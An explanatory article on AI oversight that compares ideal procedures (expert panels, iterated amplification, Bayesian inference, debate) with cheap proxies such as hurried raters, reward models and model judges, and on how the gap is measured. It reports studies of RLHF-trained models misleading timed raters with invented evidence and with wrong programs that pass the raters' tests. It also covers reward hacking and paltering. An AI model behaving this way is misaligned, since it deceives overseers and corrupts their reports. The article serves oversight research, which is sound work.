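# Measuring what is lost when ideal oversight procedures are replaced by cheap proxies

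## How an ideal oversight procedure becomes a cheap signal

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging what the system produces and correcting it, during training or after release. Many proposals describe an ideal procedure, the one people would use if time, money and computation were unlimited. A group of experts might deliberate for days over one answer, or a computer might weigh every hypothesis about what its users want. Developers cannot run such a procedure at the scale of modern training, so they instead use a proxy, a signal or process that needs less time, money or computation, and accept some loss of accuracy or value, the size of which is called the gap.

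A reading task shows where the losses arise. In an experiment from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a language model receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments; here perhaps 3,700 words), a question about the passage and two possible answers. The model picks one answer and writes an argument for it, and someone then has to decide whether the answer is right.

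The most reliable judge here is a panel of three to five people with no time limit, who settled the correct answer to every question in QuALITY, the dataset that supplied the passages. A developer with thousands of new answers to check cannot convene a panel for each one, and instead uses a single rater with a time limit. Raters in the experiment had three minutes, which is too short to read 3,700 words at an ordinary pace, let alone check an argument against them.

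Single raters are still too slow and expensive to follow a model through its training. So developers collect a stock of human judgements and train a reward model on it: a model that predicts which of two responses a judge would prefer and, to do so, gives each response a score. The standard version turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

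If one argument scores 2 and its rival scores 1, the reward model predicts that a judge would choose the first about 73 per cent of the time. In the last step, the developers adjust the language model until its responses score highly. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For example, a policy might argue for one answer to a question six times in ten and for another four times in ten, and training changes these probabilities.

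This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, gather human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Lambert illustrates the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model trained only on internet text names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated facts about the year. A model that has also gone through RLHF and related training names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

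### Three rewards, and what each step loses

Wen and colleagues give each kind of judgement a symbol. A reward, in their notation, is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The oracle reward, R*, represents what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer; establishing it usually takes expert evaluators with no time limit. The human reward, R^human, is the verdict that developers collect in practice, typically from one person in a hurry. The training reward, R^train, is the automatic score against which the policy trains. The chain of substitutions is then:

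R* → R^human → R^train → policy

In the first step, the judge loses time and has to work alone. Earlier research reviewed by Wen and colleagues found that people in this position rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. These mistakes are biased in one direction. Adding more hurried raters averages out random mistakes, but it does not remove a bias that the raters share.

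In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic question of whether a quick rating expresses a preference at all. Behavioural scientists have documented for sixty years that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If they are right, some ratings depend more on how the developer asked the question than on what the rater values.

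At the second arrow, a machine imitates the rater. It makes errors of its own because it learns from a finite sample, and it also picks up the rater's errors. In a second task in Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, people had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so R^train counted a program as good if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. It matched the verdicts better than R*, which required a program to pass every test and had a correlation of only 0.49 with them.

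For any single response, the total error splits into the two losses so far:

R* − R^train = (R* − R^human) + (R^human − R^train)

Both brackets may be small on average over ordinary responses, but the third arrow matters because training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A response can score highly either because it is good or because R^train overestimates its quality, so errors that were rare in the original sample can become common in the trained policy. If human raters make the same errors, R^human rises along with R^train, and a spot check by a person won't reveal the problem. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved the trained models' outputs more often, though correctness barely improved.

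Their experiment doesn't fully fit the chain because one of the two reward models for the reading task was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit. Haste at the first step therefore cannot be the whole explanation there.

### How hard to push on the score

Developers limit the damage at the third arrow by limiting how far training moves the policy. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

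KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over every possible response y. Suppose half of the original model's responses supported each of the two answers, and 90% of the trained policy's responses support the first. If we treat these as the only two possible responses and use natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.37. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. RLHF typically maximizes the average score minus a penalty, β · KL(policy ‖ original model), where developers choose β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the original model to get a higher score.

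Best-of-n optimizes for a proxy score without training the model. It draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy, a reward model, scores highest. If four arguments score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the first. If that argument scored 0.7 because of its confident tone, the procedure has selected a mistake by the reward model, and a larger n makes such mistakes more likely to be selected.

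Distillation trains one model to reproduce, in a single quick pass, the output of a slower procedure or a larger model. For example, a large model might spend minutes comparing each argument with its passage and write 100,000 verdicts. A small model then trains on those verdicts until it can give similar ones immediately. As Lambert describes, developers can also distil best-of-n by training a model on the winning responses, which is called rejection sampling. They then no longer need to draw n responses each time.

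### Three ideals

The ideal so far has been a patient panel. Theorists have proposed more ambitious ideals, three of which recur in the literature on oversight.

The first is deliberation by a person with unlimited help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version called iterated amplification. A human expert faces a question too hard to answer alone, splits it into subquestions, gives these to copies of an AI model and combines the replies. For the reading task, one copy might collect every passage about a character while another checks the order of events. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better helpers in the next round. If all goes well, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the expert. Even this procedure uses proxies. To save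 the expert's time, a second model learns to predict how the expert would split questions and combine replies, and the finished model answers without splitting the question at all. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. The program had to supply only tens of thousands of worked decompositions, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. These experiments did not test whether people can divide real questions as neatly.

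Exact Bayesian updating starts from a different thought: whatever people say or do is evidence about what they want, and a machine should weigh all of it correctly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this to the instructions themselves. An engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets about lava. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava. A Bayesian robot asks which true goals would have led the engineer to write that function for a world of grass and dirt. Goals that forbid lava fit the evidence as well as goals that ignore it, so a cautious robot stays away. In symbols, with w for a candidate goal:

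P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · V(w)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of the goal, and V(w) is how well the robot's behaviour under the written reward would serve that goal in the world the engineer had in mind. This β is the engineer's assumed skill. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the engineer could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so the sum is intractable when the set of possible rewards is large.

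Assistance games extend the idea from one written instruction to continuous cooperation. The person knows the goal and the machine does not. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the machine updates its beliefs about the goal after each of the person's actions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets such a game in a Minecraft-like world where the person wants a particular house. Earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals, but this game has more than 10^400 possible houses. That is too many for exact calculation, so a neural network has to make predictions instead.

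According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the policy that best satisfies RLHF's KL-penalized objective is a posterior distribution, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Ordinary training only approximates this posterior. Even computing it exactly would not remove the errors in R^train, because those errors are part of the evidence.

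The third ideal is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one agent, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of surveying every argument about holidays. It carries weight because each agent had every reason to attack the other's weakest point.

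The hope depends on optimal play, in which neither agent ever misses its best move. Irving and colleagues idealize the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length). They prove that, under optimal play, debate lets this judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose the question is how many primes lie below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If she lied about the total, she must have lied about at least one half, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

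Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* that such a judge needs to inspect only 23 bits if a circuit of about a million logic gates can compute the answer. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, though, and Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system can reach optimal play. They hope that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest, but say that this hope is far from a solid argument.

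### Why substitution is unavoidable

Training requires many judgements. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became the template for RLHF, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed, according to Lambert. Later datasets are far larger. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs of responses.

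Even hurried human judgement is too slow to label 26 million pairs. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took an average of 57 seconds per item, and explaining their reasoning added about five minutes. At 57 seconds per pair, one person would need some 206 working years of 2,000 hours. Three experts who each spent an hour on every pair would need about 39,000 working years in total. Liu and colleagues therefore used human annotators only in a first stage, which produced roughly a million pairs and already relied on language models for much of the labelling. They left the rest to automatic methods.

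The price gap is just as wide. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that one human preference judgement costs 1.30 to 1.55 dollars in labour, while a synthetic one costs one to two cents, including generating the conversation. Judging 26 million pairs would therefore cost at least 34 million dollars with humans and about 265,000 dollars at the cheapest synthetic rate. The human estimate is based on crowdworkers' pay, and experts cost more.

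A large enough budget could in principle pay for a patient panel for every answer, but not for the other ideals. No computer can go through 10^400 goals one by one, and nobody knows how to train a debater that never misses its best move.

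## How a gap is measured when the ideal is never run

Measuring the gap between an ideal oversight procedure and its proxy requires results from both, but for most oversight schemes the ideal has never been run. For example, nobody has trained a model on a million verdicts from panels that took their time, so nobody can compare that model with one trained on hurried ratings. Researchers therefore pick a reference standard, a procedure they can run in place of the ideal, and measure how far the proxy falls short of it.

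### Four stand-ins for the ideal

The simplest reference standard is an answer key. Wen and colleagues could count wrong approvals because every QuALITY question had an agreed answer and every program had a set of tests. A key can expose mistakes that all the judges make, which comparing the judges with each other cannot do. But a key exists only for questions that someone has already settled, and developers also want to oversee AI on questions that nobody has settled. Keys can also be incomplete. For example, a program can pass every test in a benchmark and still crash on an input the tests don't cover.

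Researchers can also treat the score from a fixed "gold" model, called the gold reward, as the truth. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's scores, then track both models' scores while training a policy on the smaller one. The gold model can score any number of responses with little effort, so these experiments can show how the loss grows as optimization continues. They don't measure how far the gold model's scores are from people's judgments. The two models may also share an architecture and training data, which would probably make the gold model easier to imitate than a person.

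Where a question has no answer key, a panel of stronger judges can take its place: experts with more time, several people instead of one, or larger models. A panel can grade an essay or a research plan, but it cannot reveal mistakes that its members share. This is a particular worry with panels of models. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), model judges agreed more closely with one another than with humans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority of three model judges matched the majority of three human experts only 69.2 per cent of the time. A reference standard that began with human labels can also come to consist mostly of model labels. For *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 directories of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper's agreement figures therefore mostly describe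 agreement with a model, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Researchers can run the ideal itself only in small problems. If a robot has 15 candidate goals instead of 10^400, a computer can apply Bayes' rule to all of them, and researchers can compare an approximate posterior with the exact one. If a debate has a few thousand possible positions, a program can search them all and find each side's best move. These comparisons measure the actual gap for a problem of that size, but an approximation that works on 15 goals may still fail on a million.

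### Agreement, value, regret and divergence

The most common figure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the proxy and the reference standard give the same verdict. Part of any agreement is luck. If two judges each approve 90 per cent of responses at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes this part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

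Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 69.2 per cent in the co-scientist study corresponds to a kappa of only 0.30.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, even though the effect of a disagreement depends on how the proxy is used. Suppose a proxy and a panel disagree on 5 of 100 answers. If developers use the proxy to estimate how many of the 100 are good, the errors shift the estimate by at most five points. If they use it to pick the best answer, and one of the five has the highest proxy score, they pick an answer the proxy misjudged.

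The difference in expected value is closer to what developers care about. The expected value V(π) is the average true reward of policy π's responses. If a policy trained with the ideal judge would be correct 80 per cent of the time and the policy trained with the proxy is correct 65 per cent of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. Studies of weak supervisors convert such differences into a share, called the performance gap recovered.

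Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen. In the best-of-4 example, the proxy scores were 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the true values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the procedure returns the first argument although the third is better, and the regret is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A proxy can have large errors and no regret, as long as it gives the best option the highest score.

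KL divergence can compare verdicts as well as policies. Suppose 70 per cent of human raters call a comment toxic, and a model judge, asked the same question many times, calls it toxic 95 per cent of the time. The majority verdicts agree, but the divergence of the human distribution from the model's is about 0.32, because the model rarely gives the answer that 30 per cent of raters gave. KL divergence does not measure how much a difference matters, so a policy that changes how it greets people can diverge more than one that occasionally recommends a dangerous dose.

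The right measure of a model judge's accuracy depends on its job. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two common jobs. If the judge filters content, the relevant measure is how often it would allow or block the same items as the population of raters. If it estimates how common toxic output is, false alarms and misses can cancel out, so a judge that often disagrees with the raters may still estimate the rate correctly.

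### Dividing the loss among the steps

With a measure of value in hand, one can try to assign the total loss to the steps of the chain. Let π\* be the policy that developers would get by training on the oracle reward R\*, π^human the policy from training on R^human, and π^train the policy from training on R^train. Let π^final be the policy they release, perhaps after distilling it into a smaller model. If R\* measures the value of all four, then:

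V(π\*) − V(π^final) = [V(π\*) − V(π^human)] + [V(π^human) − V(π^train)] + [V(π^train) − V(π^final)]

Each middle value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, which makes this a telescoping sum. The earlier split of R\* − R^train described the error on a single response, whereas this one also counts how training changes which responses the policy gives.

A bracket can be negative. For example, a reward model trained on thousands of hurried ratings averages out some of the raters' random errors, so a policy trained on that model may be better than one trained on the raw ratings.

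The equation seems to give each step a cost of its own, but the costs depend on one another. Suppose a developer could measure these four values:

| | Patient raters | Hurried raters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained directly on the raters' verdicts | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Policy trained on a reward model of those raters | 0.85 | 0.60 |

If the developer first replaces patient raters with hurried ones, the hurry adds 0.10 to the gap and the reward model then adds 0.20. If the developer introduces the reward model first, it adds 0.05 and the hurry then adds 0.25. The total is 0.30 either way. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.175 for hurry and 0.125 for the reward model, but neither number is the effect of any change the developer could make.

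The strength of optimization matters in the same way. Errors in the reward model have no effect under best-of-1 but may determine the result under best-of-1,000. A substitution that seems to do little harm in a study with careful annotators and light optimization may therefore do much more in a product with less careful annotators and heavier optimization.

### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

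Medical researchers have long made a similar substitution. A trial that waits for patients to die or survive can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint that changes sooner, such as tumour size. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known failure. Irregular heartbeats are associated with cardiac death, and a new drug was approved because it reduced them. Later trials found that the drug increased deaths. One of these trials tested encainide and flecainide in 1,498 heart attack survivors whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the patients randomly assigned to take either drug had died, compared with 26 of those assigned to take a placebo.

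*Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper showed that this can occur even when a surrogate meets the criteria statisticians had previously proposed.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways it can arise, and each has a plausible counterpart in language model training. First, the treatment may harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, training that rewards detailed answers might also teach a model to invent details. Second, something else may drive both the surrogate and the outcome. Capable models write fluently and answer correctly, so fluency and correctness go together across ordinary models, but training for fluency alone need not make a model more capable.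 Third, the surrogate may improve in one group while the outcome improves in another. For example, scores may rise on easy questions while accuracy rises only on some of the hard ones.

The risk that a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient therefore depends on the size of the two effects as well as their correlation. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues illustrate this with the joint distribution of effects across many trials. Such harm can occur despite a strong correlation when the typical benefit is small, but it is unlikely when both effects are large and positive, even if the correlation is weak. If the same holds for reward models, small gains in score should be trusted least.

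Economists have tried to make surrogates more reliable by combining several. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) define the index as the expected long-term outcome given a set of short-term outcomes and background facts. Suppose that among past pupils, each extra point in mathematics was associated with a graduation rate 2 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 8 percentage points.

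The prediction is valid under three assumptions. The treatment must be as good as random after accounting for background facts. It must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones, a condition called surrogacy. And the short-term outcomes must predict the long-term one equally well in the old data and the new. Surrogacy is the hardest to defend. For example, smaller classes might also build persistence, which affects earnings without appearing in test scores. Surrogacy usually can't be tested, because one dataset records the treatment and the other records the long-term outcome.

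Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index by hiding data they had. A Californian job-training programme had followed participants at four sites for nine years. They removed the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and the record of who had received training at the other three, then predicted the missing effect from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and benefits. The estimate came close to the real effect on employment, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller. Surrogate indices showed more bias in nine long-running trials in development economics, where they underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations.

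### Checking a cheap score against a few good labels

Unlike these economists, developers of language models need not wait nine years for an outcome. They can generate responses from a new policy today and pay for trusted labels on a few of them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) turns this into a procedure. A cheap model judge gives every response a score, S, and a trusted source, the oracle, gives a small share of the responses a label, Y. The procedure then fits a function f that predicts Y from S, and optionally from other features such as response length. The predicted value never falls as the judge's score (or an index combining it with those features) rises.

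For each response, call the difference Y − f the residual. Then Y = f + (Y − f). Averaging both sides over the responses of any policy π gives E_π[Y] = E_π[f] + E_π[Y − f], and therefore:

E_π[Y] − E_π[f] = E_π[Y − f]

The left side is the error in the policy's estimated value, and the right side is the policy's mean residual. The derivation uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it holds for any judge and any f, however poor. Developers can therefore estimate the error without knowing the policy's true value, by averaging the residuals on a random sample of its responses.

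Suppose the calibrated judge gives policy A an average of 0.70 and policy B an average of 0.80, while their true values are 0.70 and 0.60. A's mean residual is 0 and B's is −0.20. A developer who looks only at the scores will release B, with a regret of 0.10. This could happen if f was fitted to A's responses and B writes longer answers that the judge overrates. More scores from the same judge would not help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons contain no information about how much of a preference is due to quality rather than bias. Trusted labels would help. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 labels on B's responses will estimate the mean residual to within about 0.06, which is enough to rank A above B.

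The mean residual itself has two sources:

E_π[Y − f] = E_π[μ_π − μ_base] + E_π[μ_base − f]

Here μ_base is the average true label among the base policy's responses with a given score and features, and μ_π is the same average for the new policy. The last term is calibration error, which shrinks as developers label more of the base policy's responses. The term before it is the transport gap, which arises when a score of 0.8, for example, goes with good answers from one policy and mediocre answers from another. Labeling more of the base policy's responses cannot remove this gap. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new policy. If the mean residual differs significantly from zero, developers should recalibrate or refuse to report an absolute value.

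They tested the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt: a base model, a copy with a different random seed, a larger model, the base model with altered instructions, and one told to give poor and confusing answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, about 16 times as expensive, was the oracle. With oracle labels on 5 per cent of the prompts, the calibrated scores put 99 per cent of policy pairs in the right order. This cost $4.05, about 14 times less than the $55 for having GPT-5 label everything. These figures exclude the cost of the audits.

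Calibration improved ranking by less than the 99 per cent figure suggests. Averaged over all sample sizes and label budgets, accuracy was 94 per cent, and the raw judge scores already ordered 90.9 per cent of pairs correctly. Calibration helped much more with absolute values, reducing the typical error by about 70 per cent. Without it, 95 per cent confidence intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, because a large sample produces a narrow interval around a biased estimate. Intervals that allowed for bias and for uncertainty in f contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

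The three ordinary alternatives to the base model passed the audit. The deliberately unhelpful one failed because the judge had badly overrated its answers, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked last despite the overrating, so the audit corrected its score, but the ranking needed no correction. A subtler policy, close in quality to the others, would be a harder test.

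*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalyses a public sample from the benchmark and supports the same conclusion. Across 480 responses, the correlation between judge and oracle was only 0.39, and the judge gave 61 per cent of the responses exactly 0.85. But when two responses had different scores, the judge's order matched the oracle's 73.6 per cent of the time. The judge gave tied scores in nearly half of 49 comparisons on the same prompt, mostly where the two policies were similar.

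A judge can have a mean residual of zero and still be unreliable on some subjects. If it overrates legal answers by 0.2 and underrates an equal number of medical answers by 0.2, the errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the check within subgroups and bands of scores to find such patterns. Calibration can also fail if the labelled sample has the wrong mix. In a separate experiment on preferences between two responses, about 51 per cent of the cases were wins; when only 30 per cent of the calibration cases were wins, the estimates were 0.14 too low.

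The largest limitation is that the oracle was itself a model. The benchmark shows that a cheap model can predict the average scores of an expensive one from the same company. It doesn't show whether GPT-5's scores match what people want, and Landesberg and Narayan treat the choice of oracle as outside their scope. They also ran a smaller experiment in which GPT-4o mini judged its own programs on tasks with an answer key. The audit found a mean residual of −0.065, which means the model overrated its own work on average.

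### The ceiling set by disagreement among raters

When people take the oracle's place, their disagreements limit how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose 70 per cent of raters would call a certain response helpful and 30 per cent would not. A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen rater 70 per cent of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen raters will agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Researchers often treat agreement between humans as the ceiling, which sets it too low.

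In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56 per cent of the time, while a model agreed with the human majority 72 per cent of the time. If every pair of arguments were equally divisive, 56 per cent agreement would mean that about 67 per cent of people favour the more popular argument. A judge that always chose that argument would match one rater 67 per cent of the time and the majority of three raters about 75 per cent of the time, because voting removes some of the noise. The model's higher agreement rate therefore comes partly from comparing it with a majority vote instead of with one person.

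A fairer comparison checks both the model and a person against another person. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7 per cent of the time on whether a response broke a rule, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9 per cent of the time. With only 90 comparisons between humans, chance alone could produce a difference of two points.

Noise in human ratings does not always explain why a judge disagrees with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine raters had an average correlation of 0.967, so a judge that departs far from their average on those 300 responses is probably wrong. In other tasks, people and models have trouble with the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which draws on 14 studies, found that agreement between models and people falls sharply on texts that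 divide people. The paper attributes much of this drop to ambiguous texts or instructions, but difficult texts that cause both people and models to make mistakes could produce the same pattern. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

One response is to let the judge abstain. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) describes a system that aims to agree with the majority of human annotators at a rate the user chooses. It sets a confidence threshold, and either sends cases below it to a stronger model or leaves them unjudged. With a target of 90 per cent agreement on summaries of online posts, the system met the target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 trials but judged only 55.7 per cent of the cases. The agreement rate covers only the judged cases, and people tend to find the omitted ones more subjective.

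Guerdan and colleagues object to forcing raters to choose a single answer, and recommend asking them to mark every answer they consider reasonable. A rater may think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable descriptions of a comment. If human raters who must choose one usually tick "not toxic" and a model usually ticks "toxic", this counts as a disagreement in the agreement rate, even though both would accept either answer. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual method of validation selected one that performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by their method.

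## Hurried human judgement in place of full deliberation

The first step in the chain replaces careful judges with hurried ones. Wen and colleagues compared hurried and careful verdicts on the same material, and tested whether training a model makes hurried raters easier to fool. They concluded that it does. Other researchers often cite this result, but a 2026 re-examination found serious faults in the training.

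### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

For the three-minute reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering. They earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one. For the ten-minute programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems. They could write their own tests and run the programs.

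The panels supplied the answer key for QuALITY. For APPS, the key was a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, which people also wrote without a time limit. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and collected verdicts on a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. Raters did not know which version had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Two of the three runs trained Meta's Llama 2 on questions about passages from QuALITY. One of these used a "task-specific" reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other used a "general" reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The third run rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. None of the rewards used the timed raters' verdicts, so the experiment shows how hurried people judge a finished model but not what happens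 when a model trains on their verdicts.

| Training run | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate, which the researchers calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any run. After the task-specific training, the raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than choosing between two answers by tossing a coin.

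Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the increase. Reduced effort does not explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Models that the researchers trained on the true answers became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the rewards caused the increase.

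The outputs suggest how raters went wrong. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending choice A and end by defending choice B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and people found their invented evidence more believable. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3 per cent, but only the original model's program failed any of the rater's own tests.

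### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on this work. When they reran the QuALITY training with the general reward, each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The model that Wen and colleagues started from already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

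A possible explanation is that the code cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The policy could therefore only guess at most answers. The reward model could not correct it, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument but never the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the story supported it.

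They then fixed the run by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

Because the repair changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues ran a further check. They kept the new model and prompting but brought back the two original faults: shortened passages and a reward model that was not given the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly mattered. But the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return even with both faults in place, which shows that it was fragile. In their summary, they attribute the pattern entirely to the two faults, which is more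 than this check supports.

They did not repeat the human study, the run with the task-specific reward or the programming run. A single repaired run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and their academic budget was tight. For the programming task, they only inspected the data. Roughly 30 per cent of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit, so the policy saw them incomplete, and its programs had to fit the same limit. They suspect the limit encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow, but did not test this. Nobody has yet measured how often a properly trained model would fool a rater with three minutes.

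The original authors replied that they had left the information out deliberately. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long text against every answer, so a reward model without the text imitates realistic supervision. They added that widely used training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. The first point has some merit, since hurried people do rely on how plausible an argument sounds. But the raters in the experiment had the passage and could look things up, while the reward model could do neither. The paper also presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention either fault.

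Before reinforcement learning, hurried raters already misjudged about four in ten outputs on QuALITY and three in ten on APPS, even with the whole passage available and a bonus for being right. It is unclear how much training adds to those errors. The false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points after training, but the two largest increases came from runs in which the policy had little chance to learn the right answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that training increases such errors. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent, and in a marketplace test it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). However, that test did not measure how often people believed the misleading language.

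### Time, practice, help and expertise

The QuALITY panels had more time than the raters, but they also had more members and no model arguing for a wrong answer, so even the four-in-ten figure doesn't measure the effect of haste alone. Other experiments come closer to separating these influences.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with sufficient time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people with insufficient time. The reported statistics imply that time explained about 6 per cent of the variation in these judgements that other factors did not explain, which is a moderate effect. Among people with sufficient time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0 per cent on trustworthiness, while those without access scored 44.3 per cent, although the paper advises caution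 about such small differences.

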